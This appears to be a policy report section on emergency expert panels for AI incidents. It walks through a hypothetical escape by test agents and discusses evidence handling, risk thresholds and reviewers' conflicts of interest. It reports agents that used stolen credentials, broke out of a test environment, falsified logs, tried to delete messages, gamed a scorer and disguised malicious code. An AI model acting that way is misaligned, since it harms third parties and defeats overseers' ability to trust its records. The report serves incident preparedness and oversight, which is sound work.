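The best arrangement is probably a small permanent duty team, at a body such as the UK AI Security Institute or NIST's AI centre, backed by a roster of experts. An ad hoc group would be cheapest if serious incidents were rare. But Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life with AI agents, which would justify paying a few people full-time. Improvised groups also have a poor record. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, governments built their response networks during the crisis, according to Mengesha and colleagues, who draw on Chatham House's case studies.

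Such a panel could be national or international. A national panel has a single decision-maker and one set of secrecy laws, but only the United States and China have many leading developers on their territory. Panels in most other countries would be advising on a model made abroad. An international panel could share scarce specialists across time zones. Chatham House recommends rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together and have agreements with developers. These teams would both advise and help run the response, so the people judging the evidence would also be acting on it.

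International panels can meet quickly. The WHO picks its emergency committees from a standing roster, and its committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020, the same day as SAGE. It could meet that quickly because countries had agreed the rules 15 years earlier. But its members disagreed, and the WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January. No such treaty exists for AI, so the practical course is to set up national panels now, use the same contract for each, and let experts from allied countries sit on them.

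### What the published proposals rest on

Several groups have recommended such preparations, mostly by reasoning from analogies and hypothetical scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three invented scenarios and proposes an emergency response unit, a hotline staffed by AI specialists, triggers set in advance and regular drills. Somani and colleagues want developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience modelled its framework on Britain's approach to biological threats. The recommendations in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, include making NIST's AI centre the federal lead on AI risks and holding regular exercises with companies and non-profits.

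The proposals agree on much, including the need to name who is in charge and to rehearse. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups cite one another and borrow from the same few fields. None of the groups says who should sit on an advisory panel or how a minister would convene one overnight.

Mengesha and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach, rating 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis against 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. In a pilot they rated 13 of the 65. They judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 in most of the scenarios that called for it. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. Coordination ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, and they recommend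 choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis now. Naming one takes little effort, so a government doesn't need strong evidence to do it. The ratings are weak evidence, since team members made them, at most twice each, and the team considers the results tentative. The method also doesn't cover when to activate any of these measures.

The RAND exercises led to a similar conclusion. Players wanted a capability to analyse AI models quickly but weren't sure whether the government should build it or borrow it from the laboratories. The exercises could not settle that because they provided an expert, who briefed the players at the start of each half and took their questions, whereas in a real incident much of the problem would be finding that expert.

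An exercise for an advisory panel should therefore test the process of convening it. CISA ran a comparable test in the second of its 2024 exercises, when it tried out a draft of its playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. A government could go further at little cost by having someone phone the duty adviser without warning at five on a Sunday morning and record how long it takes for four experts to join a call and for a developer to show them one real log.

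## What should experts be shown, and how should they answer, in the first 24 hours?

Experts who join an emergency call need a one-page briefing, the original records and supervised access to the model involved. They should give a probability, rate the evidence behind it, record any disagreement and say what would change their estimate.

Suppose a British developer is testing 200 agents running on an unreleased research model. On a Tuesday afternoon, a hosting company finds that somebody has used stolen passwords to log in to three customer servers, and traces the traffic to the developer. At 4 p.m. the hosting company phones the AI panel's duty advisers. Several hundred firms, including payment companies, rely on a commercial agent that the developer built on an earlier version of the same model.

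| Hour | On the call | Question | Answer | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (4 p.m.) | Two duty advisers, the developer's on-call engineer, the hosting company | Should the test stop, and what must the developer keep? | Stop every agent at once and keep everything | The engineer cuts off the agents |
| 2 (6 p.m.) | The panel's six core members, the researcher running the test, the hosting company, the chief executive | Should the commercial service close for two days? | 1–10% chance of very large damage if it stays as it is; low confidence | The chief executive keeps it open with a new safeguard |
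| 6 (10 p.m.) | The core panel, California duty advisers, the hosting company | How far did the agents get? | Into at least five servers | The developer warns two more server owners |
| 12 (4 a.m.) | The second shift, the developer's test team, the chief executive | Should the commercial service close after all? | 0.2–2%; moderate confidence; one member says 6% | It stays open and keeps the safeguard |
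| 24 (4 p.m.) | Both shifts, the chief executive, a government official | Can the test restart? | Not yet | The test stays off for a week |

### Hour 0: stopping the agents and keeping the evidence

The engineer can stop the test without a panel's permission, because stopping it might cost the developer only £50,000 in lost work. The duty advisers mainly make sure that nobody destroys the evidence. A joint cybersecurity advisory described in Security Magazine lists failing to save important logs among the common mistakes in incident response. Another is acting on affected systems too early, which can prompt the attacker to change tactics.

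The second mistake is easier to avoid when the attacker is the developer's own agent, because the developer can cut off all 200 agents in the same second. Stopping them one by one would be riskier, since agents that share messages, as OpenAI's did, could react to the others being stopped. The engineer should also freeze the machines instead of deleting them, and copy the logs to a computer the agents never had access to.

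SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its records, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering. One simple precaution is to take a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. If the engineer sends the duty advisers the fingerprints of all the logs by 4:30 p.m., the panel can check later whether anyone has edited the logs since. The fingerprints can't show whether the agents edited the logs before then.

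OpenAI copied its agents' message board on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy in a way that mattered, but couldn't rule it out. A copy taken on 12 July, if anyone had known to take one, would have left much less doubt.

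### Hour 2: the first briefing

The engineers who know most are still busy containing the incident, so the first briefing should fit on one page and take one person about 15 minutes to write. In the example it might contain:

- What the developer knows, with the source of each fact. The hosting company's logs show logins to three servers from 2:50 p.m. The engineer cut off all 200 agents at 4:09 p.m., according to the test system's own log. The commercial agent shares most of its training with the research model.
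- What the developer doesn't know. Nobody has checked whether the agents left anything running on the servers, or whether the commercial agents have ever done anything similar.
- The decision due. By 7 p.m. the chief executive must decide whether to close the commercial service for two days.

The developer's explanation should go on a separate sheet, which the panel reads after the facts. In the example, the developer thinks the agents obeyed commands an attacker had hidden in a web page. That is quite possible, though it would also suit the developer by putting less of the blame on the model. The panel needs to hear the explanation because the developer knows its own systems best, but if it is listed among the facts, people will soon repeat it as fact.

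Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack later needed correction or clarification. On 29 July Forlini reported the standard account at the time, that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Four weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked. A developer acting on the first account might have hidden the answers and restarted the test, leaving in place the impossible tasks that drove agents to cheat. Forlini also reported that Hugging Face had to clarify its account of Modal, a cloud company. The agents had used a Modal customer's unsecured program as a base, but Modal's own systems were intact.

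The victim should be on the call too. OpenAI discovered its own role only when it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Each company held half of the evidence, and they put it together in one conversation.

The call should use the panel's separate phone lines, because an agent with access to the developer's internal chat could read the plan for shutting it down. Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in Security Magazine, says US government guidance is for organisations to assume their main communication channels may fail in a crisis, and to test backups such as radios and text-message phone trees beforehand. He starts many of the exercises he runs by taking away the client's email and Teams. The panel should also switch off any meeting assistant that runs on the developer's models,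 which is easy to forget because such assistants often join calls automatically.

### What the answer should look like

The chair should ask each member to write down an estimate before anyone speaks, so that the most senior member doesn't set everyone else's number. The written answer at hour 2 might then read:

> The panel estimates a 3% chance (range 1–10%) that the commercial service's agents will cause about £500 million of damage if the service runs unchanged for the next 48 hours. Confidence is low because nobody has searched the commercial agents' logs. One member puts the chance at no more than 2% because most customers limit what the agents can spend. If a search of the logs confirmed even one case, the panel would advise closing the service immediately. If it found none, the panel would probably lower its estimate to below 2%.

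Experts should specify the event, its size and the period their estimate covers, because "the risk is low" could mean many different things. They should also state their confidence separately from the probability. A 3% estimate based on a month of searched logs is much less likely to change by morning than a 3% guess, and the chief executive should know which one they have before making any decision that is hard to reverse.

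The dissent and the reason for it take one sentence. SAGE's consensus statements often left out dissenting views. The last two sentences are probably the most useful part, because they set out what the developer's staff should do next. Without them, the engineers might have spent the evening on the three servers, which matter little to the decision on whether to close the commercial service.

Wijk and colleagues often wrote that they "cannot rule out" something, but they usually explained how likely they thought it was and why. In an emergency the phrase is risky without that explanation, because experts can't rule out most bad things and a minister who hears it alone learns nothing about whether to act. A rough probability is better, even if the experts are embarrassed by how rough it is.

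### When a small chance is enough to act on

A chief executive who hears "1–10%" still has to turn it into a yes or a no. The simplest rule compares what a precaution costs with the loss it would prevent. If the precaution costs C, and would avert a loss L that has probability p, then doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution pays when C is smaller than that, or when

p > C / L

Suppose that closing the commercial service for two days would cost the developer and its customers £20 million, and that the damage the panel fears would cost £500 million. Closing is worthwhile if the probability of that damage is above 20 / 500, or 4%. The panel's estimate of 1–10% falls on both sides of this threshold. The expected loss is £5 million at 1%, which is less than the cost of closing, and £50 million at 10%, which is more. An estimate of 5–10% would have justified closing, even though the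 experts would have been no more certain about what would happen. The chief executive therefore needs evidence that could move the estimate clearly above or below 4%, and here the way to get it is to search the commercial agents' logs.

The rule assumes that the precaution works completely, but many precautions don't. If a precaution prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). A £20 million closure that prevented half of the damage would be worthwhile only if p were above 8%.

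A cheap precaution can be worth taking even if it prevents only part of the damage. Suppose that requiring a human to approve each commercial agent's first login to any system would cost the developer £2 million in delays over the two days and halve the expected damage. The threshold for this precaution is 2 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.8%. The panel's entire range is above that, so the precaution would be worth its cost.

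| Average cost if the chance of damage is | 1% | 4% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | £5m | £20m | £50m |
| Require approval for first logins | £4.5m | £12m | £27m |
| Close for two days | £20m | £20m | £20m |

The chief executive can order the approval step at hour 2 without waiting for anything. With that option available, closing is the best choice only if p is above about 7%, because the approval step removes half of the danger. So the panel should always ask what else the developer could do besides closing or carrying on. Saul (2026), whose team at Amazon's cloud business handles customers' incidents, recommends that companies build a decision tree before any incident, covering what they can isolate without breaking their live service and what doing nothing would cost. A developer that had done this would have estimated C before the call.

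The rule also leaves out the value of waiting for evidence. Suppose, ignoring the approval step for simplicity, that a ten-hour search will move the panel's best estimate from 3% to either 10% or 1%. The chance of the higher figure must be two in nine for the average to stay at 3%. Closing now costs £20 million, and staying open whatever happens costs £15 million on average. Waiting, and closing only if the estimate rises to 10%, costs about £11 million on average, including the risk that the damage happens during the ten hours.

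That calculation assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the two days. If more than about 60% of it fell within the first ten hours, waiting would be the worse choice, and the chief executive would have to decide based on what the panel already knew. This is usually the situation when agents are still attacking somebody. Waiting for more evidence is good advice only when the panel knows when the evidence will arrive and it could change the decision.

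The rule works even less well for irreversible harm, such as a death or the theft of a model's weights, which can't be recalled once copied. Setting L very high doesn't solve the problem. With L at £50 billion, the threshold falls to 0.04%, and no panel can tell 0.04% from 0.4% that quickly. Following the rule would then mean closing almost any service on almost any day. For harms of that size, the decision-maker is better off choosing a default beforehand, such as closing the service until the panel finds positive evidence of safety. But closure can also do irreversible harm if hospitals depend on the service.

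The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose the developer would pay £15 million of the £20 million closure cost but only £50 million of the £500 million damage, because strangers would bear the rest. Its threshold would be 30%, so a chief executive who followed the company's interests would stay open at every estimate the panel gave. The panel should count the costs to everyone, and the government should see the same page as the panel.

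### Hour 6: records that may be wrong

By 10 p.m. the developer has searched its transcripts and found agents logging in to three servers, but the hosting company's network log shows logins to five. The panel should trust the network log, because the agents had no control over it, and the developer should warn the owners of the other two servers at once. The transcripts also show that the first stolen password was in use before any agent had opened a web page. That rules out the developer's theory, first heard four hours earlier, about hidden commands on a web page.

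Transcripts can mislead experts even when no one is lying. Most of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' machines sometimes reset and wiped the latest entries. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. The agents also passed files to each other through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, and a copy of the message board could not show these transfers.

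Agents had also falsified some of the records on purpose. The researchers' automated search for tampering missed some of these cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

Besides the victim's logs, the panel should ask for records that the agents could not have touched, such as the network provider's logs or bills for computing time. CISA published a logging guide for US civilian agencies in August 2026. Its main test, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, is whether people can use the logs to reconstruct what happened. AI developers could try that test before an incident by asking a colleague to rebuild one hour of an ordinary agent's work from the logs alone.

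### Reading more than people can read

OpenAI's agents took 3,779 actions against Hugging Face on the first day of the attack and 7,677 on the third, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At one minute per action, one person would need 63 hours to review the first day. Forlini reported that most of the actions failed, so most of that reading would have been wasted, but nobody could have known which parts to skip.

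Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting through security alerts helped to spot the intrusion. The company then ran AI agents over the full log of the attacker's activity, which held more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted traces that would help to recognise the attacker, listed the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. By Hugging Face's own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days. The estimate is of speed, which is easier to measure than accuracy.

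The first models Hugging Face tried refused the work, because an investigator has to paste in real attack commands and the safety filters on commercial models could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Anthropic's models refused a large part of it, according to Forlini. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, so the stolen passwords in the logs never left its systems. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of filter in GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned it off for them.

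Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run on your own machines before an incident. A panel should do the same, because it would otherwise have to ask the developer under scrutiny for permission to read the evidence with that developer's model, and the request could take an evening.

Limits on how fast the transcripts can be read also matter. Suppose there are 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each. Reading them all once takes about 65 minutes at the 40 million tokens a minute that OpenAI first allowed the researchers, and less than seven minutes at the 400 million it allowed later. An investigation needs many readings, because each answer raises another question, so the difference could determine whether the panel has anything to report by hour 6.

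The tools also make mistakes that a tired human might not notice. One of the researchers' AI agents left out a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third failed to make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label. When the researchers asked another agent to check that account, it suggested that the account had been too harsh.

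The researchers couldn't check everything by hand, because their tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. They also made mistakes. For two of their three visits, they thought PHASEONE was a stage of some large project, before learning it was an agent's name. A panel working at hour 6 would have far less time to find such an error.

Johnson reports that the October guidance warns developers against relying only on AI systems to watch and restrain their models. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in the same month that developers do rely on them almost entirely, because there is so much data. Both points are right, and a panel is in the same position as the developers. It can't do the reading without AI, so it needs cheap ways of finding out how wrong the AI is:

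1. Plant false cases. Engineers hide 20 invented break-ins among the logs and count how many the tool finds.
2. Ask for the line. The tool must give the exact place in the log for every claim, and a person looks up the claims on which the decision depends.
3. Read a random sample of what the tool called harmless. If a person checks 60 such transcripts and finds nothing, the share of bad ones that slipped through is very probably below 5%. (For n clean checks, the 95% limit is about 3 / n.)
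4. Use a second model from another developer, and look at where the two disagree.

The second model is a weaker check than it appears, because both models may miss the same problems. Using it does at least avoid asking a model to judge its own copies, as the METR and Redwood researchers did.

### Hour 12: running the model again

Overnight, the developer's staff finish searching the commercial agents' logs. The agents completed 1.2 million tasks in the past month, and the search tool found no case in which one used a password its customer had not supplied. The tool caught 18 of 20 planted cases, so it probably misses about one in ten. Allowing for that, the 3 / n rule gives a true rate of no more than about three in a million tasks. The agents do about 80,000 tasks in two days, so the chance of even one attempt in that time is at most one in five. The panel thinks that no more than one attempt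 in ten would do damage on the feared scale. Multiplying the two gives 2%, the top of the new range.

The other piece of work is a replay of the incident with fake passwords. The research model tries to use them in 61 of 200 runs, but in only three when the developer swaps the impossible task for a possible one. The commercial model never tries in 200 runs of either kind, but 200 runs without an attempt rule out only rates above 1.5%, and at that rate the commercial agents would make 600 attempts a day. For the commercial service, the log search is much better evidence than the replay. The panel should tell the chief executive this, because a live demonstration is more persuasive than a search report.

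METR has published a list of what outside investigators need. According to The Decoder, they should be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. METR would also like them to remove parts of the training data and measure the effect. Only running the models, seeing the transcripts or environments, and interviewing staff are realistic in a day. METR says a narrower first investigation could give people the basic facts sooner.

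Letting experts run the model may be the hardest part to arrange. Wijk and colleagues never could, because OpenAI had encrypted the research model and locked it away, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking up a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it left nobody able to test whether the model would do the same again. Supervised access is a reasonable compromise. Two of the developer's engineers could unlock one copy on machines with no outside connection. The panel's specialist would choose the tests and watch them run, and the engineers would then lock the copy up again. The machines need to be secured more carefully than the original test environment, because the model has already escaped from that one.

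One member still says 6%, pointing out that the tool searched only for stolen passwords and that an agent could do harm in other ways. The objection is fair, and the panel includes it in its answer, noting that a broader search by the following evening would address it. The 6% estimate doesn't change the decision, because with the approval step in place, closing is worthwhile only above about 7%. An estimate of 9% would have made the chief executive's decision harder.

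### Hour 24: whether to restart

By the next afternoon the developer has fixed the network setting that let the agents out and wants to restart its test. The panel replies that the fix closed the gap but did not change the behavior seen in the 61 runs. It sets three conditions for a restart: the developer must remove the impossible tasks, an outside security firm must try to break out of the repaired environment, and the replay must be run again with the new tasks.

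A week's delay would cost the developer about £300,000 and another escape perhaps £30 million, so delaying is worthwhile if the chance of another escape is above 1%. The panel puts that chance at 5–15% if the test restarts today. This estimate is less precise than the one the chief executive received at four in the morning, but the whole range is above 1%, so nobody needs to narrow it.

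## How can a panel handle conflicts of interest when most experts depend on AI companies?

A panel can use experts with ties to AI companies if it knows about those ties before the first call and keeps each person from working on answers in which they have a direct stake. Excluding everyone with a tie would rule out most people who can interpret an agent's transcripts, because they work for a developer, used to work for one, or need a developer's permission to study its models. The need for permission is the hardest tie to manage because it affects even researchers who take no money from developers.

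### How each tie could bend advice

Experts with ties to an AI company may play down a danger to please the company, but those ties can also lead them to overstate the danger.

| Tie | Why an expert might play the danger down | Why an expert might play it up |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the developer | Fear for the job, or loyalty to colleagues who ran the test | A wish to be proved right after arguing against the test |
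| Shares | A serious finding could cut their value | A finding against one developer could help a rival whose shares the expert owns |
| Research grant | The company may not renew it | Funders who worry about catastrophic risks may give more after an alarming case |
| Free model access | Losing it would stop the research | A wish to show that the company hasn't bought them |
| Hope of future access | A harsh reviewer may not get a second invitation | Serious incidents create work for reviewers |
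| Work for a rival | The rival's models may have the same fault | The rival would gain customers if the service closed |
| Public stance on AI risk | The expert has called such fears exaggerated | The expert has predicted this kind of incident |

Shares have become a bigger problem since Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Suppose a former employee on the panel still owns 5,000 shares, worth $415,000 at that price. Advice that cut the price by 10% would cost that person $41,500, probably far more than the panel would pay them. A member who learns that an agent has escaped could also sell before the public finds out. The panel's contract should therefore ban members from trading AI companies' shares between activation and publication. Holdings through a broadly diversified pension fund aren't worth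 worrying about.

Charitable funding can tie researchers indirectly to an AI company. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the biggest private funders of AI safety research, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Decision-makers should know this before acting on advice from researchers the two men fund, though it doesn't show that those researchers are less critical of the company.

A disclosure form that asks only about money would miss the positions experts have taken in public. A scientist who has spent ten years predicting that AI agents will escape, or ridiculing the idea, may find it harder to change their mind than to give up a consulting fee.

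### The dispute over the METR–Redwood review

The review of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 is the best test so far of whether outsiders can stay independent when they rely on a developer for everything they see. Wijk and colleagues did the review unpaid, in line with METR's usual policy. METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove, though AI companies give it access to their models and free credits for using them.

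OpenAI had more influence through the terms, since it chose which dates the researchers could examine. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones that METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was useful because impossible tasks had driven agents to cheat, but the answer also moved some of the blame from OpenAI's model to the test. The terms left out three of METR's published topics: whether the behaviour fitted a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

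OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' recorded reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It commented on emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response.

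Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This helps readers, but it rests on the researchers' own view of what was important. In a more revealing footnote, they write that they were conscious their work might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

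The day after publication, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The *New York Times* covered the story in early September. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, told the paper that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property (AI Now Institute, *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*). Other critics argued online that nobody would call the review independent in any other industry, since OpenAI could have withdrawn the researchers' access, credits or future invitations if it disliked the findings. One thought the researchers should have pulled out publicly rather than accept limits that hid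 how the agents had first learned to cooperate.

Wijk and colleagues partly addressed the concern about conflicts of interest in their report. They wrote that OpenAI answered their questions openly and shared extra data at their request, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. If they had pulled out, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

The critics are probably wrong that the researchers softened their findings, since the report contains plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. But they are right about the scope, because the terms excluded OpenAI's own conduct, including its plans to prevent a repeat. A panel that accepts a developer's list of questions would have the same blind spots, even if its members were honest.

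### Redaction and access in METR's other reviews

Companies other than OpenAI also have this kind of influence over reviewers. No company could block publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint review of four developers, but each could drop out silently or redact its own confidential information. METR admitted that its need for good relationships had shaped this design. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

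In October 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the company's risk report or cut any part of the review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic cut nothing, although the review found its evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR's terms allowed it to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

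The reviewers with the stronger formal rights therefore lost more of their evidence to redaction, probably because they had seen much more of it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single internal report, whereas the November review drew on far deeper access. An emergency panel can avoid most of this trade-off, because its full advice goes to the decision-maker and the government first, and redaction affects only the version the public reads later. Limits on what the panel may ask would do more harm than redaction.

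### What METR proposed

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal for wider investigations that METR published before its researchers went to OpenAI. Developers would log every case in which an agent clearly went against the intentions of its developer or users, and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely, and would check whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The August review answered most of the questions about behaviour but none about training.

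METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it would come after an emergency panel had finished. Capacity is also a problem because METR documented 44 incidents in its spring report. If three researchers spent a month on each, the work would take 11 person-years.

The proposal would give reviewers much better access, but developers would still decide whether to grant it. Anthropic has moved furthest in this direction. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promised METR access like that of its own employees and said independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They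 can't do this work without Anthropic's permission, which looks like operational dependence even though they don't need its money. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consultancy with a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models, so it must be applying its standard fairly loosely.

A month after the review, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders' verdicts are not enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants the evidence itself made public. That would also limit the effect of conflicts of interest, since other scientists could check a biased reviewer's reasoning. This check can't help in the first hours of an incident, when publishing the logs might help an attacker, but it is a good reason to publish as much as possible afterwards.

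### The WHO's secret committee

When a new influenza virus spread in the spring of 2009, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) convened an Emergency Committee and kept the members' names secret, apart from the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect on such a declaration, so the committee's advice was worth a great deal to the industry.

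The 2009 flu pandemic was milder than governments had feared, and many had vaccine left over. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, a *BMJ* investigation, that scientists who helped write the WHO's earlier advice on stockpiling antiviral drugs had taken fees from the drugs' makers. The WHO had not published those ties. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO's secrecy the same month. The WHO released the names of its emergency committee's members in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Five had declared links with drug companies, either personally or through their laboratories.

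Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, led an outside review that reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing and noted that the critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence. The reviewers found secrecy understandable for a committee that met once but unsuitable for one that sat for more than a year. They asked the WHO to be more open about how it chose experts and handled their interests. The WHO now publishes the names of emergency committee members and a summary of the interests they have declared. In 2024 its member countries agreed to add to the international rules a duty to share each committee's membership.

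The committee's members were probably honest, but nobody outside could check for 15 months, so suspicion grew. SAGE made the same mistake in early 2020 by withholding its members' names. An AI panel that sits for a week could reasonably withhold names from the public for a day or two, but the decision-maker needs to see every member's interests immediately.

### The EU's rules

The EU has stricter rules for its scientific panel on AI. The AI Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Each member makes a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must manage possible conflicts. The European Commission appointed the members in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their employers.

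The rule is very broad because "provider" covers any company that puts its own AI system on the market. But the Act doesn't define independence, so it's unclear whether a professor who uses free credits from OpenAI, or whose doctoral students usually go on to work there, would qualify. The rules would still suit an emergency well, because the declarations would already exist when an incident began.

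### Which remedies are worth the time

Disclosure is the quickest remedy. The roster can hold a declaration for every expert, so at activation the duty adviser needs to ask only whether anything has changed and whether the expert has ties to the developer involved, its rivals or the incident's victims. Disclosure is weak by itself, though. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to offset the bias. The result may not carry over from coins to AI incidents, but it is a good reason to manage ties as well as declare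 them.

Recusal is the obvious next step. On the Cyber Safety Review Board, members who worked for a competitor stepped aside from the whole review, which made sense for a seven-month review. An emergency panel of six is too small to lose people that way, so members should step aside only from the questions where they have a conflict.

| Person | How far did the agents get? | Should the service close? | Can the test restart? |
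|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Witness | Witness | Witness |
| Former employee who owns shares | Answers | Steps aside | Steps aside |
| Researcher with free credits from the developer | Answers | Answers, with the tie on record | Answers, with the tie on record |
| Rival's employee | General questions only, without seeing the logs | Steps aside | Steps aside |
| Prominent critic or defender of AI companies | Answers | Answers alongside someone with the opposite view | Answers alongside someone with the opposite view |

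The developer's staff should serve as witnesses because they know the most about the incident and have the most to lose. They explain what happened, answer questions, and leave before the members write down their estimates. The chair should also hear from the engineers for ten minutes without their managers present. This arrangement takes very little effort and lets the panel use nearly all of the staff's knowledge.

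The chair can also calculate the panel's estimate twice, with and without the people who have declared ties. In the earlier example, closing the commercial service was worthwhile only if the chance of damage was above about 7%. Suppose five members without ties estimate 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 5%, an average of 3.4%. A sixth, who works for a rival and should have stepped aside, estimates 30%. That raises the average to almost 8%, and the chief executive closes the service because of one person's estimate. If the sixth member had said zero, the average would have fallen only to 2.8%. When risks are small, an expert who exaggerates can distort an average much more than one who plays the danger down. The median (the middle value) barely moves in either case, so the chair should report it too.

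Pairing experts with opposed views is less reliable. It can expose weak arguments, and it is probably the only remedy for public commitments, because experts can't give these up the way they can sell shares or resign from a post. But two committed opponents may use up half of a short call and leave the decision-maker with a stalemate. The chair should ask each of them which finding in the logs would change their mind, then send the engineers to look for it. Pairing also implies that the two views are equally well supported, and they may not be.

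Public funding takes the longest and would do the most good. The credits that Wijk and colleagues used were worth about $400,000, which a government could easily pay for each serious incident. But a publicly funded panel would still need developers' permission unless it had a legal right to see the evidence. Even the UK AI Security Institute depends on agreements with developers. According to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would make independent verification mandatory, and OpenAI has backed that provision. Such a law would also need to say who chooses and pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and many of the ratings were far too generous.

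### Would strict rules leave anyone who understands the system?

Strict rules that bar people from the panel entirely would exclude some of the best experts. A ban on former employees would exclude Khlaaf, who is tough on the industry, and a ban on accepting free credits would exclude METR. For an unreleased research model, the only people who know the system well may be a few dozen of the developer's staff.

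The objection that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude too many experts is much weaker if the rules vary by question. Finding out where an AI agent went takes detailed knowledge of the system, and people with ties to AI companies can help because others can check their answers against the logs. Judging whether to close a service depends more on estimates that nobody can check in time, so independence matters more. That judgement also needs fewer specialists, since the panel has already heard the technical facts from the witnesses.

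There are also more independent experts than one would expect from the objection. The Commission found 60 for its panel under the AI Act's rule, although only some could interpret an agent's transcript at short notice. A round-the-clock rota for one country needs about 12 people. Government institutes could fill many of those places, and former staff of a developer could qualify for others by selling their shares.

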